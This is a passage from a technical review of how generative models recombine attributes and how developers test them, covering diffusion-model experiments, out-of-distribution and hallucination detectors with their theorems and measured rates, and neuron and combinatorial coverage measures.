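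Without the extra information, the diffusion model failed on all the examples with such a requirement. It also failed on most of the comparison examples without one, so its failures are not good evidence that these requirements caused them. The program's search also missed something, because the network failed on eight other examples in which the program found no such requirement.

Tests on small maps can easily miss this kind of failure. After repair, a cell's colour could depend on random numbers up to 804 cells away, while the test maps were 256 cells wide. With dependence at that range, the theorem guarantees an invalid window only within a stretch longer than the map. A test map with no invalid windows is therefore weak evidence that a larger map will have none. The same concern applies to any generator whose users request longer or larger outputs than the developers tested.

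### Different combinations matter more than extra images

A developer who wants a generator to recombine attributes reliably also has to decide how many combinations to include in its training data. Sethi and colleagues, who ran the earlier experiments with circles and arrows, studied this by training models on part of a grid of combinations and asking them to generate the rest. Every individual value, such as red or square, appeared in training.

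One experiment used models trained on 8, 16 or 24 of the 32 combinations of four shapes and eight colours, with 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images in total. Accuracy on the held-out combinations rose as the models were trained on more combinations, even though each combination then had fewer images. Adding images of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy. With 24 combinations and 10,000 images, the models got both shape and colour right on all eight held-out combinations.

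That perfect score does not guarantee a very low failure rate. Sethi and colleagues drew 20 images of each combination, so each trained model passed 160 tests. Even if those tests were all independent, the 3/*n* formula only limits the failure rate to about 2%.

They also varied the number of shapes and colours while keeping the training set at about 15,000 images. When each shape appeared with two colours on average, accuracy on new combinations was around 40%. With four colours it was between 59% and 100%, and with six or more it was always 100%. The number of colours each shape appears with in training may therefore be a better guide to accuracy than the percentage of combinations covered.

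Other pairs of attributes were less predictable. The table gives the average accuracy of six trained models on held-out combinations, with the two attributes scored separately. On combinations from their training data, these models all averaged at least 99%.

| Attributes | About 25% of combinations in training | About 75% in training |
|---|---|---|
| Colour / position | 97.4% / 99.5% | 100% / 100% |
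| Colour / shape | 94.5% / 93.2% | 100% / 100% |
| Colour / count | 79.9% / 38.2% | 99.9% / 97.4% |
| Position / size | 99.8% / 46.3% | 100% / 99.7% |
| Position / shape | 97.6% / 12.9% | 100% / 100% |
| Position / rotation | 64.9% / 5.6% | 100% / 100% |
| Size / shape | 26.2% / 34.4% | 72.3% / 93.7% |
| Count / shape | 69.6% / 13.3% | 46.4% / 10.0% |

A model with a near-perfect score on training combinations could therefore get almost any score on new ones. Developers could not have predicted these differences from the training scores, and would have had to hold out some combinations and test the models on them.

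The table somewhat exaggerates the benefit of coverage, because models trained on more combinations also got more images and more training steps. The experiment with a fixed number of images avoids part of this problem. The percentages are also approximate, because Sethi and colleagues added combinations when needed to include every value. For count and shape, the smallest grid, the models nominally trained on 25% of the combinations actually saw half of them.

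Count and shape is the only pair for which coverage helped with neither attribute. Most pictures at 75% coverage contained touching objects that had merged. The scoring program marks a merged object as the wrong shape, so the low shape score partly reflects spacing mistakes.

Variety also matters within a single attribute. When Sethi and colleagues trained models on arrows at every whole degree between 45° and 315°, accuracy outside that range averaged 68%. It was 14.7% for a model trained only on angles 30° apart, from 45° to 285°, even though that model drew its training angles perfectly. The narrower range explains part of the gap, but even within 10° of its training range, the model's accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 99.2% for the models trained on every degree.

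These results do not show what would happen in the earlier worked example with a million combinations. Its 50,000 training images cover at most 5% of them, but if the attribute values are random, the images show each shape with each colour about 500 times. If a model only needs to see every pair of values, 5% coverage might work very well. Sethi and colleagues mostly tested grids with two attributes. They also trained a model on four attributes, and it got all four right on every new combination within the training range, but it had seen 75% of that grid.

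### When one value is out of range

When one attribute leaves its training range, the model can get other attributes wrong too. In the four-attribute model, an unfamiliar position reduced accuracy on shape from 100% to 32% and on size to 79.5%, although the requested shapes and sizes were all familiar. Accuracy on colour stayed at 100%. An unfamiliar size had no effect on position, shape or colour.

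The same thing happened in models with two attributes. When the requested position was out of range, accuracy on familiar sizes fell from nearly 100% to 8.9%, and accuracy on familiar rotations fell to 54.4%. An automated check of position alone would miss these errors, though it would still reject many of the same pictures because the models rarely got an unfamiliar position right either.

As with the arrows, copies of a model trained with different random seeds can differ at counting outside the training range. All three copies of one model always drew the right number of circles when asked for two to seven. When asked for zero, one, eight or nine, they averaged 52.5% accuracy, but one copy failed on every number except zero.

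Using a different or larger network improved extrapolation for some attributes but not others, so success with one attribute is poor evidence about another. Replacing the standard network with a U-Net, an older design of about the same size, raised accuracy on out-of-range counts from 52.5% to 79.6%. But it lowered accuracy on out-of-range rotations from 68% to 11.2%, the score a program would get by always drawing the nearest training angle. A network with 14 times as many parameters improved average results for count and position but not for size or rotation.

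### How the training objective and the request affect recombination

Bradley's grid and list contained the same locations, but the models that used them had different limits. Sethi and colleagues also found that the form of a request mattered. Their standard models received a size as a number. They trained one other model that received a sentence stating the size, processed by a text network called CLIP. This model still drew every training size correctly, but accuracy on sizes between the training values fell from 96.8% to 13.3%, and it drew none of the sizes outside the range correctly. Although they trained only one such model, the gap is far larger than the differences between copies of the standard model. Most image generators take requests as text, so a developer should not assume that these generators can interpolate just because a model with numerical inputs can.

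What an image generator predicts during training also matters. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) compares DiT, which predicts continuous numbers, with MaskGIT, which turns a picture into codes from a fixed list, much like the tokens of a language model, and learns to predict those codes. In a test with photographs of faces, both models were trained on four of the eight combinations of gender, hair colour and smile. When asked for an unsmiling man with blond hair, which was not among the four, DiT produced a convincing face and MaskGIT produced a badly distorted one.

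DiT and MaskGIT differ in several ways, so Farid and colleagues changed one feature at a time. The method of compressing pictures made little difference. Hiding part of the picture during training, as MaskGIT does, didn't explain its weaker recombination of attributes either, because a model that did this but predicted continuous numbers recombined them well. Predicting continuous numbers instead of codes brought the biggest improvement. However, this change also alters the model's input, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the input.

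Farid and colleagues also trained two versions of a model that generates driving videos, holding out two combinations of turn direction and time of day. The continuous version did 2.6 times as well as the discrete version on one combination and 3.1 times as well on the other, but both had only modest accuracy. A discrete model can also recombine. MaskGIT, which is discrete, handled new combinations considerably better when Farid and colleagues gave it an additional training task with continuous targets.

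Missing labels also caused failures. In one experiment, Farid and colleagues hid each attribute's label with a probability of 10% during training, and new combinations then usually failed, even when the final request specified every attribute. Reducing precise values to two broad categories also made the results less reliable, and combining the two changes had the worst effect. Captions of real pictures are usually both vague and incomplete, so experiments with perfect labels may overstate how well commercial generators handle new combinations.

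These experiments may also make automated checks look better than they are. Farid and colleagues trained their scoring programs on all the combinations, including those they had withheld from the generators. Bradley's counting program similarly learned from scenes with up to ten objects. This is a sensible way to measure generators in an experiment, but a developer has no examples of entirely new outputs to train a checking program on. The geometric rules of Sethi and colleagues don't have this problem, but few requirements are as simple as the radius of a circle.

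A generator that fails one of these tests may still have the necessary parts. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, start with one picture of a combination absent from training. They search for nearby peaks in the model's probability distribution, select several that match different aspects of the picture, and combine them into a target that guides sampling. On coloured digits and faces, this worked better than using the closest category from training.

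The method requires a picture of what the user wants, so it can't establish that an entirely new kind of output is valid. But it shows that a different sampling method can produce different combinations from the same trained model.

### Combining skills in text

Language models are harder to study this way, because researchers rarely know everything in the training data and can't describe a text by a few attributes. In 2023, Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal proposed a theory in which each text uses several basic skills, such as metaphor or logical deduction. Under this theory, models can competently combine more skills at once as they grow, including in combinations missing from the training data, which can't contain them all because there are too many.

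Later that year, Arora, Goyal and colleagues turned this idea into a test called Skill-Mix, in which a model must write a short text about a given topic using several randomly chosen skills. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, which the researchers took as a sign that it was not merely repeating combinations from its training data.

A rough calculation illustrates the argument. With 1,000 skills there are about 8.25 trillion sets of five, and pairing each set with one of 100 topics gives 825 trillion possible requests. A training set of 15 trillion tokens contains about 300 billion passages of 50 tokens. If each passage used five skills, the training data would cover at most 0.04% of the possible requests.

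One objection is that a passage may use more than five skills. A passage with ten skills contains 252 sets of five, which would raise the maximum coverage to about 9%. Even so, if a model succeeded on 30% of random requests, at least 21% of all possible requests would be both successful and absent from the training data. The argument does not require searching the training data, but it depends on the list of skills and on the grader.

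This is good evidence that a model can recombine skills, but not that it does so reliably, since the model in the example still fails on 70% of requests. A higher score would support a claim about the failure rate on random sets of skills, but users don't choose skills at random. The original test also relied on language models as graders, with people checking some of the results. A grader has to recognise all five skills in a combination that it may never have encountered either.

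Farid and colleagues ran a more controlled test in 2025 with Llama-3.2, an open language model. The task was to combine four playing cards into an arithmetic expression with a given value. Each training problem used one of two special rules, which either restricted the target value or doubled the value of red cards. The test problems used both rules at once. The model solved 4.87% of the test problems when it reasoned step by step in words, and 12.33% when it used a method that carries out the intermediate steps in continuous numbers.

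Farid and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, and a single small task is weak evidence about larger or newer language models. The results are still compatible with the success on Skill-Mix, because ordinary text combines a skill like metaphor with many other skills, whereas the card problems in training never combined the two rules. In Sethi and colleagues' experiments, shapes likewise became reliable in new colours only after each shape had appeared in several other colours.

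## Detectors of unfamiliar outputs: theorems and measurements

An out-of-distribution detector scores how much an input or output differs from the training data and flags high scores. Developers can build one from familiar examples alone and run it on every output after release, so it seems a natural safeguard for untested outputs. Its usefulness depends on whether it detects unfamiliar outputs that its developers didn't anticipate, and on how often unfamiliar outputs are invalid.

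### How a detector scores an output

The simplest score is likelihood, the probability that a model gives to an output. For text, researchers usually convert it to perplexity, which adjusts for length. Less probable text has a higher perplexity. For example, if a model gives every token in a sentence a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4.

Other detectors measure distance in feature space. A network turns the output into a list of numbers, called features, and the detector calculates how far they are from the training data's average. The Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation relative to its usual size. A deviation of 5 is large for a feature that normally varies by 1 and small for one that normally varies by 10.

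Detectors for language models often use token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens. The entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability, and about 0.69 if two tokens have half each. Another method, which takes more computation, is to draw several answers to the same prompt and measure how much they disagree. Semantic entropy, for example, groups answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and then calculates the entropy of the groups. Token entropy and disagreement measure the model's uncertainty, which is only an indirect sign that an output is unlike the training data.

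*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) follows the common practice of setting the detector's threshold so that 95% of familiar examples held back from training pass. This fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%, but the share of unfamiliar items that pass depends on what they are. In one test, the familiar items were BBC news articles, which the summarising model PEGASUS had been trained on. With a Mahalanobis score, 92% of articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* passed as familiar, but only 2.4% of Reddit posts did.

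Averaging the features of all the tokens in a text can hide what is unusual about it. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with two-token texts in which each token has two features. In familiar texts, the tokens are near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while in unfamiliar texts they are near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both kinds average to (0, 0), so a detector that uses the average can't distinguish them. This is a small case of recombination, because every value is familiar and only the pairing is new. Their method, AP-OOD, learns which tokens to weight more heavily, and it reduced the share of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles that passed as familiar from 92% to 13%.

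Researchers also report a detector's AUROC, the chance that it gives a random unfamiliar item a higher score than a random familiar one. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%.

### Why high likelihood does not mean familiar

In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that image models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to the kind they were trained on. Perplexity also did poorly on text. When Hofmann and colleagues used it to score PEGASUS's summaries, the AUROC for CNN and *Daily Mail* articles was 42%, worse than guessing. They cite an earlier finding that a summariser trained on BBC articles often outputs "All images are copyrighted" for CNN articles. A model can assign a stock phrase like this a high probability even though it is useless as a summary.

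One explanation is that the likeliest output can be very unlike a typical one. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. In 100 tosses, the likeliest sequence is all heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with ten tails. But all heads comes up only about once in 38,000 sets of 100 tosses, because many sequences contain some tails. A detector that flags low likelihood would accept all heads more readily than any other sequence. Developers could also flag unusually high likelihoods, but an unfamiliar output with an ordinary likelihood would still pass.

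Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh argued in 2021 that even a perfect model of the probability density isn't enough to identify anomalous outputs, because density depends on how we describe the outputs. Suppose a generator draws squares whose sides are spread evenly between 1 and 10 cm. If we describe the squares by side length, they all have the same density. If we describe them by area, the largest squares have a tenth of the density of the smallest. If we describe them by the logarithm of side length, the largest have ten times the density of the smallest. A density threshold could therefore flag the large squares, the small ones or none. This argument applies to continuous outputs such as pictures. The probability of a string of tokens doesn't depend on the description in this way, but the problem with the coin remains.

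Even a detector that recognised every unfamiliar output could not reliably tell which outputs were valid, because a new proof can be correct and popular misconceptions are familiar but false. In the earlier worked example, the training data covered at most 5% of a million possible pictures. If users requested all million equally often, a perfect detector of new combinations would flag at least 95% of the pictures, however well the generator had drawn them.

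### When detection is not learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study a learner that must choose a detector from a given family after seeing only familiar examples. Like the hallucination detectors in the earlier theory, the learner has no negative examples. Detection is learnable if the detector's error approaches the lowest error possible within the family as the examples accumulate, at a rate that holds for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

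Their four impossibility theorems cover two measures of success, the error rate and the AUROC.

| Measure | Pairs of distributions allowed | Detection is not learnable if |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Any | At least two detectors in the family flag different outputs |
| Error rate | Only pairs that do not overlap | The family has a finite VC dimension, some detector flags any given output, and there is no limit on how many different outputs a detector can accept |
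| AUROC | Any | Two detectors in the family rank some pair of outputs in opposite orders |
| AUROC | Only pairs that do not overlap | The family has a finite VC dimension, any output can rank as the most suspicious, and there are enough possible outputs relative to the VC dimension |

When familiar and unfamiliar outputs overlap, the best decision depends on how common the unfamiliar ones are. Suppose 10% of familiar pictures and 50% of unfamiliar ones are blurry. If only 1% of all pictures are unfamiliar, nearly all the blurry ones are familiar, and the detector should accept them. If half of all pictures are unfamiliar, most of the blurry ones are unfamiliar, and the detector should flag them. The training data contain only familiar pictures, so they can't be used to determine which case will apply.

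If familiar and unfamiliar outputs do not overlap, a perfect rule for separating them exists, but the family of rules available to the detector may not contain it. A family with a finite VC dimension does not include a correct boundary for every possible familiar region, and the unfamiliar outputs may lie where the boundary is wrong. In ordinary classification, by contrast, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that learning is possible. Finite VC dimension is a realistic condition, since Fang and colleagues note that neural networks with suitable activation functions generally have it.

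There are exceptions. Detection is learnable if the number of possible outputs is finite, all the familiar examples belong to one class, familiar and unfamiliar outputs don't overlap, and the family contains practically every possible detector. The learner can then accept everything it has seen and flag everything else. For the million pictures in the worked example, it might need about 37 million training examples to guarantee an average false-alarm rate below 1%, and it would also flag every recombination, including the valid ones.

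Fang and colleagues show that when only finitely many familiar distributions are possible, detection is learnable if and only if a single detector can come close to the lowest possible rates of both false alarms and misses for every unfamiliar distribution. They conclude that no single algorithm will work in every setting, but detection can succeed when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both subject and style.

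### Positive results under a weaker standard

Detectors do reasonably well on many benchmarks, which seems hard to reconcile with these theorems. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) partly reconciles them by distinguishing two standards of learnability. Uniform learnability requires a single number of examples, fixed in advance, to be enough for every pair of distributions. Non-uniform learnability lets the number depend on the familiar distribution, but the learner must eventually stop and produce a detector that meets the target with the chosen confidence. This learner can determine when it has finished, unlike the earlier learners that succeed only in the limit.

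| What the learner can assume | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar regions do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known width separates them | Yes | Yes, if the size of the familiar region has a known limit |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities changes gradually | Yes | Yes, if the size of the familiar region has a known limit |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
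| As above, and the familiar distribution has a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

The result in the first row is stronger than Fang and colleagues' version because it holds for any family of detectors and under the weaker standard. The proof uses cases in which a perfect detector accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. No method can identify the missing number from a finite sample. The same cases also refute a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, since this family of detectors has a VC dimension of only 1. If 10% of outputs are unfamiliar, accepting everything gives an error rate of 10%, and Garov and Chaudhuri show that no method can guarantee an error rate below 9% for every pair of distributions that don't overlap.

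If a gap of known width separates familiar from unfamiliar outputs, the learner can accept every output less than that distance from a training example. It then never accepts an unfamiliar output, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill the familiar region. But the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the region is ten times as wide as the gap, filling it takes roughly ten examples along a line, 100 in a square and 10^100 in 100 dimensions. A good feature space may need far fewer dimensions, but the guarantee then depends on the gap still existing in that space.

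If the region of familiar outputs is convex, the learner can accept everything inside the convex hull of the training examples. Convexity means that any point on a straight line between two familiar outputs is also familiar. This assumption is risky for generators, because some of their invalid outputs lie on such lines.

### Invalid outputs between familiar ones

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on 5,000 black-and-white pictures with three columns. The first column could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a probability of one half. No training picture contained the same shape twice, but about 5% of the generated pictures did.

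To find the cause, they trained models to generate single numbers. The training data formed three narrow clusters around 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A value of 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the centre of the nearest cluster and practically never occurs in the data. Yet some of the 100 million numbers sampled from the model fell between the clusters. These stray numbers became rarer with more training data, more sampling steps or a wider gap between clusters. In a two-dimensional version with 25 clusters, stray points appeared only between clusters that were nearest neighbours.

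The score, which is the direction in which the model moves a noisy sample, switches from pointing strongly towards 1 just below 1.5 to pointing strongly towards 2 just above it. With almost no noise left, it goes from about −190 at 1.49 to +190 at 1.51. The network learns a smoother function, so the pull near the middle is too weak and some samples stay there. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network's score with the exact one, the stray samples disappeared, which is good evidence that smoothing causes them.

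The evidence for the shapes is less direct. Aithal and colleagues plotted the network's internal features, because a picture with two squares is not a pixel-by-pixel average of two training pictures. In the plot, pictures with two squares fell between those with a square at the top and those with a square at the bottom. They made the plot with t-SNE, which can distort distances, so it supports the explanation but is a weaker test than the experiment with the exact score.

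Their detector uses the fact that these samples settle late. At each step, a diffusion model predicts what the finished output will be. The detector takes these predictions over a chosen range of steps and calculates their variance:

variance = average of (prediction at each step − mean prediction)².

If three successive predictions are 2.01, 2.00 and 1.99, the variance is less than 0.0001. If they are 1.2, 1.8 and 1.5, it is 0.06, and the detector flags the sample. Aithal and colleagues say in summary that the detector removes over 95% of the invalid outputs on synthetic data and keeps 96% of the rest. The individual results follow.

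| Data | Invalid outputs removed | Other outputs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in three clusters | 95% | 98% |
| Points in 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Photographs of hands | 80% | 81% |

For the last row, Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands and labelled 130 generated pictures themselves. They report that 88 had five fingers and 40 had missing or extra ones. Removing 80% of the faulty hands and 19% of the good ones would lower the share of faulty hands from 31% to about 10%. But with only 40 faulty pictures, the true removal rate for faulty hands could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 91%. They also chose different steps for different datasets, and acknowledge that the method depends on choosing the right ones.

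These experiments don't show whether the detector can distinguish valid new combinations from invalid ones. Every combination the shape rule allows was common enough to appear in the training data, so a new combination was always invalid. A developer who wants new combinations needs a detector that accepts valid ones, such as a red square, but still flags invalid ones, such as a hand with seven fingers.

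What counts as familiar can also change when a model trains on generated outputs. When Aithal and colleagues trained each new model on the previous model's pictures, the share of pictures with repeated shapes grew rapidly. Removing high-variance pictures before each round slowed this growth. Without such a filter, pictures with two squares enter the training data and become familiar, even though they still break the original rule.

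### Detectors for language models

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) combines four measures of disagreement among a model's answers. The method draws 20 answers to each question and compares each measure with its values on calibration questions that the model answers correctly. If 29 of 999 calibration questions score at least as high as the new question on one measure, the p-value for that measure is (29 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 3%. The method flags the question if one of the four p-values is very small or several are moderately small.

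The tests used four open models with about 7 to 16 billion parameters on CoQA (questions about short passages) and TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions). At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the method detected 57% to 71% of the questions likely to produce wrong answers on CoQA, and 82% to 91% on TriviaQA. Combining the measures made the results steadier. One measure, based on shared wording, was the best of all for two models on CoQA but detected only 30% to 57% of such questions on TriviaQA.

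The method guarantees that, with high probability, it flags at most a chosen share of the questions that the model answers correctly. Like conformal prediction, it requires calibration questions that resemble the new ones, and enough of them must have correct labels. Li and colleagues used 1,000, which they say is too few for a strong guarantee, and adjusted the cutoff empirically to reach a 10% false-alarm rate. More importantly, the guarantee doesn't limit how many wrong answers pass, because the method assumes nothing about what wrong answers look like.

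Drawing 20 answers takes a lot of compute, so Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, use the token entropies from a single answer. Their score compares the average and highest entropies with those in correct answers, then combines the two results. They tested it on ten models and eight sets of questions, with 500 answers for each pairing. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the AUROC ranged from 57% on NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google) to 79% on SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems). For GPT-4o-mini, it ranged from 62% to 74%. They used the same 500 answers both to calibrate and to evaluate the score, so results on new answers could be somewhat worse.

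Villani and colleagues prove that both kinds of error become exponentially rarer as answers get longer. The proof assumes that the entropies within a correct answer are independent draws from one distribution, which they acknowledge is not strictly true. The entropies used for comparison can come from calibration answers that an oracle has labelled as correct, and in the experiments the oracle was another language model, GPT-4.1-nano. If wrong answers are rare, developers can instead use all the calibration answers without any labels, and this version performed about as well. The bound on false alarms is

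exp(−2*m*(μ − μ₀)²/(log *d*)²),

where *m* is the number of tokens, *d* is the size of the vocabulary, and μ − μ₀ is the margin between the cutoff and the normal average entropy. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a margin of 0.5, the bound is 63% for a 128-token answer and does not fall below 5% until about 830 tokens. It is much tighter if the detector uses only the 20 likeliest tokens at each step. With the same margin, the bound for 128 tokens is then below 0.1%.

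Villani and colleagues note that a test based on entropy cannot distinguish wrong answers from correct ones if the entropies of both have the same distribution. Calibration does not help in this case, which could arise, for example, when the training data repeat a mistake and the model becomes as confident in it as in a fact.

Detectors based on distance in feature space have also had modest results. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapts two detectors designed for classifiers. One measures how closely the model's features line up with those of the most likely next token, and the other measures how far the features would have to move for a different token to become the most likely. On three sets of reasoning problems (CSQA, GSM8K and AQuA), the two detectors had AUROCs between 66% and 78% for two small models, compared with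 62% to 73% for perplexity and 59% to 70% for semantic entropy.

On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the better of the two reached 68%. Liu and colleagues offer no bound on errors, and they report that their method's advantage can shrink on sets with very short answers, such as TriviaQA. They had no access to the models' training data, so they estimated the average training features from each model's weights. The method therefore never directly compares an answer with the training data.

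Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same method and questions. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 92% when Li and colleagues tested it with Llama-3.1-8B, but 70% when Villani and colleagues tested it with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The models differ slightly, but how each paper labelled answers as correct probably matters more. Li and colleagues counted a question as correctly answered only if at least 18 of the 20 answers had enough words in common with the reference answer. This makes agreement between answers part of the definition of success, so disagreement predicts failure better. Villani and colleagues' labels did not require several answers to agree.

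### What a flag is worth when failures are rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when invalid outputs are rare. Suppose a generator produces one million outputs, of which one in 1,000 is invalid, and a detector flags 95% of the invalid outputs and passes 96% of the valid ones. These rates are close to Aithal and colleagues' results on synthetic data. The detector would flag 950 invalid outputs and 39,960 valid ones.

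| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Valid | 39,960 | 959,040 | 999,000 |
| Total | 40,910 | 959,090 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 40,910 flagged outputs are invalid, or about 2%. Among the outputs that pass, about 5 in 100,000 are still invalid. The detector therefore reduces the failure rate by a factor of about 19, but it also blocks 4% of the valid outputs. If a reliable oracle can check the flagged outputs, the detector also helps find failures. The oracle would find one invalid output in every 43 it checks, compared with one in 1,000 without the detector.

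The same detector looks much better when failures are common. If 5% of outputs are invalid, as in the experiment with shapes, about 56% of the flagged outputs are invalid. At the weaker rates for hands, with one output in 1,000 invalid, only 0.4% of the flagged outputs would be invalid, as would about 25 in 100,000 of those that pass. A developer therefore can't tell from an AUROC or a detection rate alone how many failures will reach users.

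The calculation also assumes that the detector will catch 95% of invalid outputs after release. Suppose half of the invalid outputs are confident errors, which the detector flags no more often than valid outputs. The detector would then miss 505 of the 1,000 invalid outputs instead of 50, and about 53 in 100,000 of the outputs that pass would be invalid. Developers can't rule this out by measuring the detection rate on failures they already know about.

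False alarms may also fall mainly on the outputs that users value most. If 4% of valid outputs are new combinations, a detector could block all of them and still pass 96% of valid outputs. To detect this problem, developers need to measure the false-alarm rate separately for new valid outputs.

A developer can treat the generator and detector as a single system and have an oracle check a random sample of the outputs that pass, which avoids relying on the detection rate. If a sample of 60,000 contained no failures, the 3/*n* formula would give an upper bound of 5 in 100,000 on the failure rate. But a system with exactly that failure rate would probably produce at least one failure in the sample, so the detector has to keep the actual rate below the one the developer needs to prove.

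## Studies of coverage measures and of checks made by sampling

Developers who can't rely on a detector after release can try to test more widely beforehand. A coverage measure quantifies how widely they have tested, for example as the share of a network's units that the tests activated or the share of attribute combinations that they included. High coverage is reassuring only if tests with higher coverage also find more faults.

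### Counting activated neurons

Programmers have long measured which lines of a program their tests run. This doesn't work for neural networks, because nearly every input runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. If a network has 52 neurons and the tests push 36 of them over the threshold, the coverage is 69%.

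Neuron coverage depends heavily on the network and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered close to 100% of the neurons. It also reports that more faulty behaviour can appear after coverage is complete.

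Later measures record more detail. One divides each neuron's usual range into, for example, 100 sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another, called NLC, has no threshold and adds up how much the neurons' outputs vary, separately and together. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out that NLC can fall when developers add tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the developers have now tested more. The inventors of NLC avoid this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Changing the order lowered it by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. NLC also has no maximum, so developers can't use it to decide when they have tested enough.

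Neuron coverage has mostly been a poor indicator of faults. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found a weak negative correlation between neuron coverage and one measure of how well a network resists small changes to its input. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults that different test sets found, and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of faults.

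Those experiments used image classifiers. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested coverage measures on language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA, in *Antidote or Placebo?*. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise, which suggests that the measures mostly respond to novelty. Coverage was a better indicator of variety, rising in 26 of 33 set-ups as the test inputs became more varied and in 30 as they included more categories. A developer could therefore use neuron coverage to detect a repetitive test set, but not to estimate how many faults remain.

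### How invalid tests inflate coverage

Some programs search for test inputs that raise coverage and make a network fail. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) examined three of them: DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic. They ran each on eight networks that recognise digits, four trained on MNIST and four on photographs of house numbers.

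Dola and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder (VAE) on each collection to decide which test inputs were valid. A VAE compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the picture from them, which works best for pictures like those it was trained on. The researchers set a cutoff for reconstruction quality by comparing digits with pictures from another collection, such as clothing for MNIST, and counted test inputs below the cutoff as invalid.

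On average, 42% of the generated inputs were invalid, but the share varied widely by method. When DeepXplore covered part of an MNIST digit, over 90% of the results were invalid, but a different way of blacking out parts of the image gave less than 1%. Every input from DeepConcolic was invalid.

Invalid inputs still counted towards coverage. In the smallest network, the first 100 valid inputs from DeepXplore activated 36 of the 52 neurons (69%). Adding the first 100 invalid ones raised this to 42 (81%). Across all the networks, programs and four coverage measures, the invalid inputs covered at least as much as the valid ones 72% of the time. A developer who aims for high coverage may therefore collect meaningless tests.

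"Valid" here means similar to the training data, so this VAE is an out-of-distribution detector with the weaknesses described earlier. Dola and colleagues chose their two datasets partly because generative models trained on them don't give misleadingly high likelihoods to unfamiliar images. The VAE could still reject an unusual but readable digit, so 42% may be too high if only images that make no sense should count as invalid.

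They also added the VAE's score to DeepXplore's search, so that it looked for inputs that were both difficult and realistic. The search then produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for MNIST and 1.6 times as many for house numbers, with neuron coverage at least as high as before. Adding the score improves tests of familiar inputs but steers the search away from unfamiliar ones.

### Covering pairs and triples of attributes

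To measure combinatorial coverage, developers list the attributes of an output and count how many combinations of two, three or more values the tests include. They don't need to inspect the inside of the network. In the earlier example of six attributes with ten values each, a random test of 10,000 pictures covered practically all 1,500 pairs of values.

A designed test can cover every pair with far fewer pictures. We number the attributes from 0 to 5 and the values of each attribute from 0 to 9, then add a spare value 10. For each choice of two numbers *a* and *b* from 0 to 10, we give attribute *i* the remainder when *a* + *i* × *b* is divided by 11. Because 11 is prime, the values of any two attributes determine *a* and *b*, so the 121 choices produce every pair exactly once. We can then replace the spare value with any real one.

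The table shows how much of each kind of combination the two tests cover.

| Attributes combined | Possible combinations of values | Covered by 10,000 random pictures | Most that 121 designed pictures can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,500 | practically 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 20,000 | over 99.9% | 12% |
| 4 | 150,000 | 63% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 600,000 | 10% | 0.12% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.012% |

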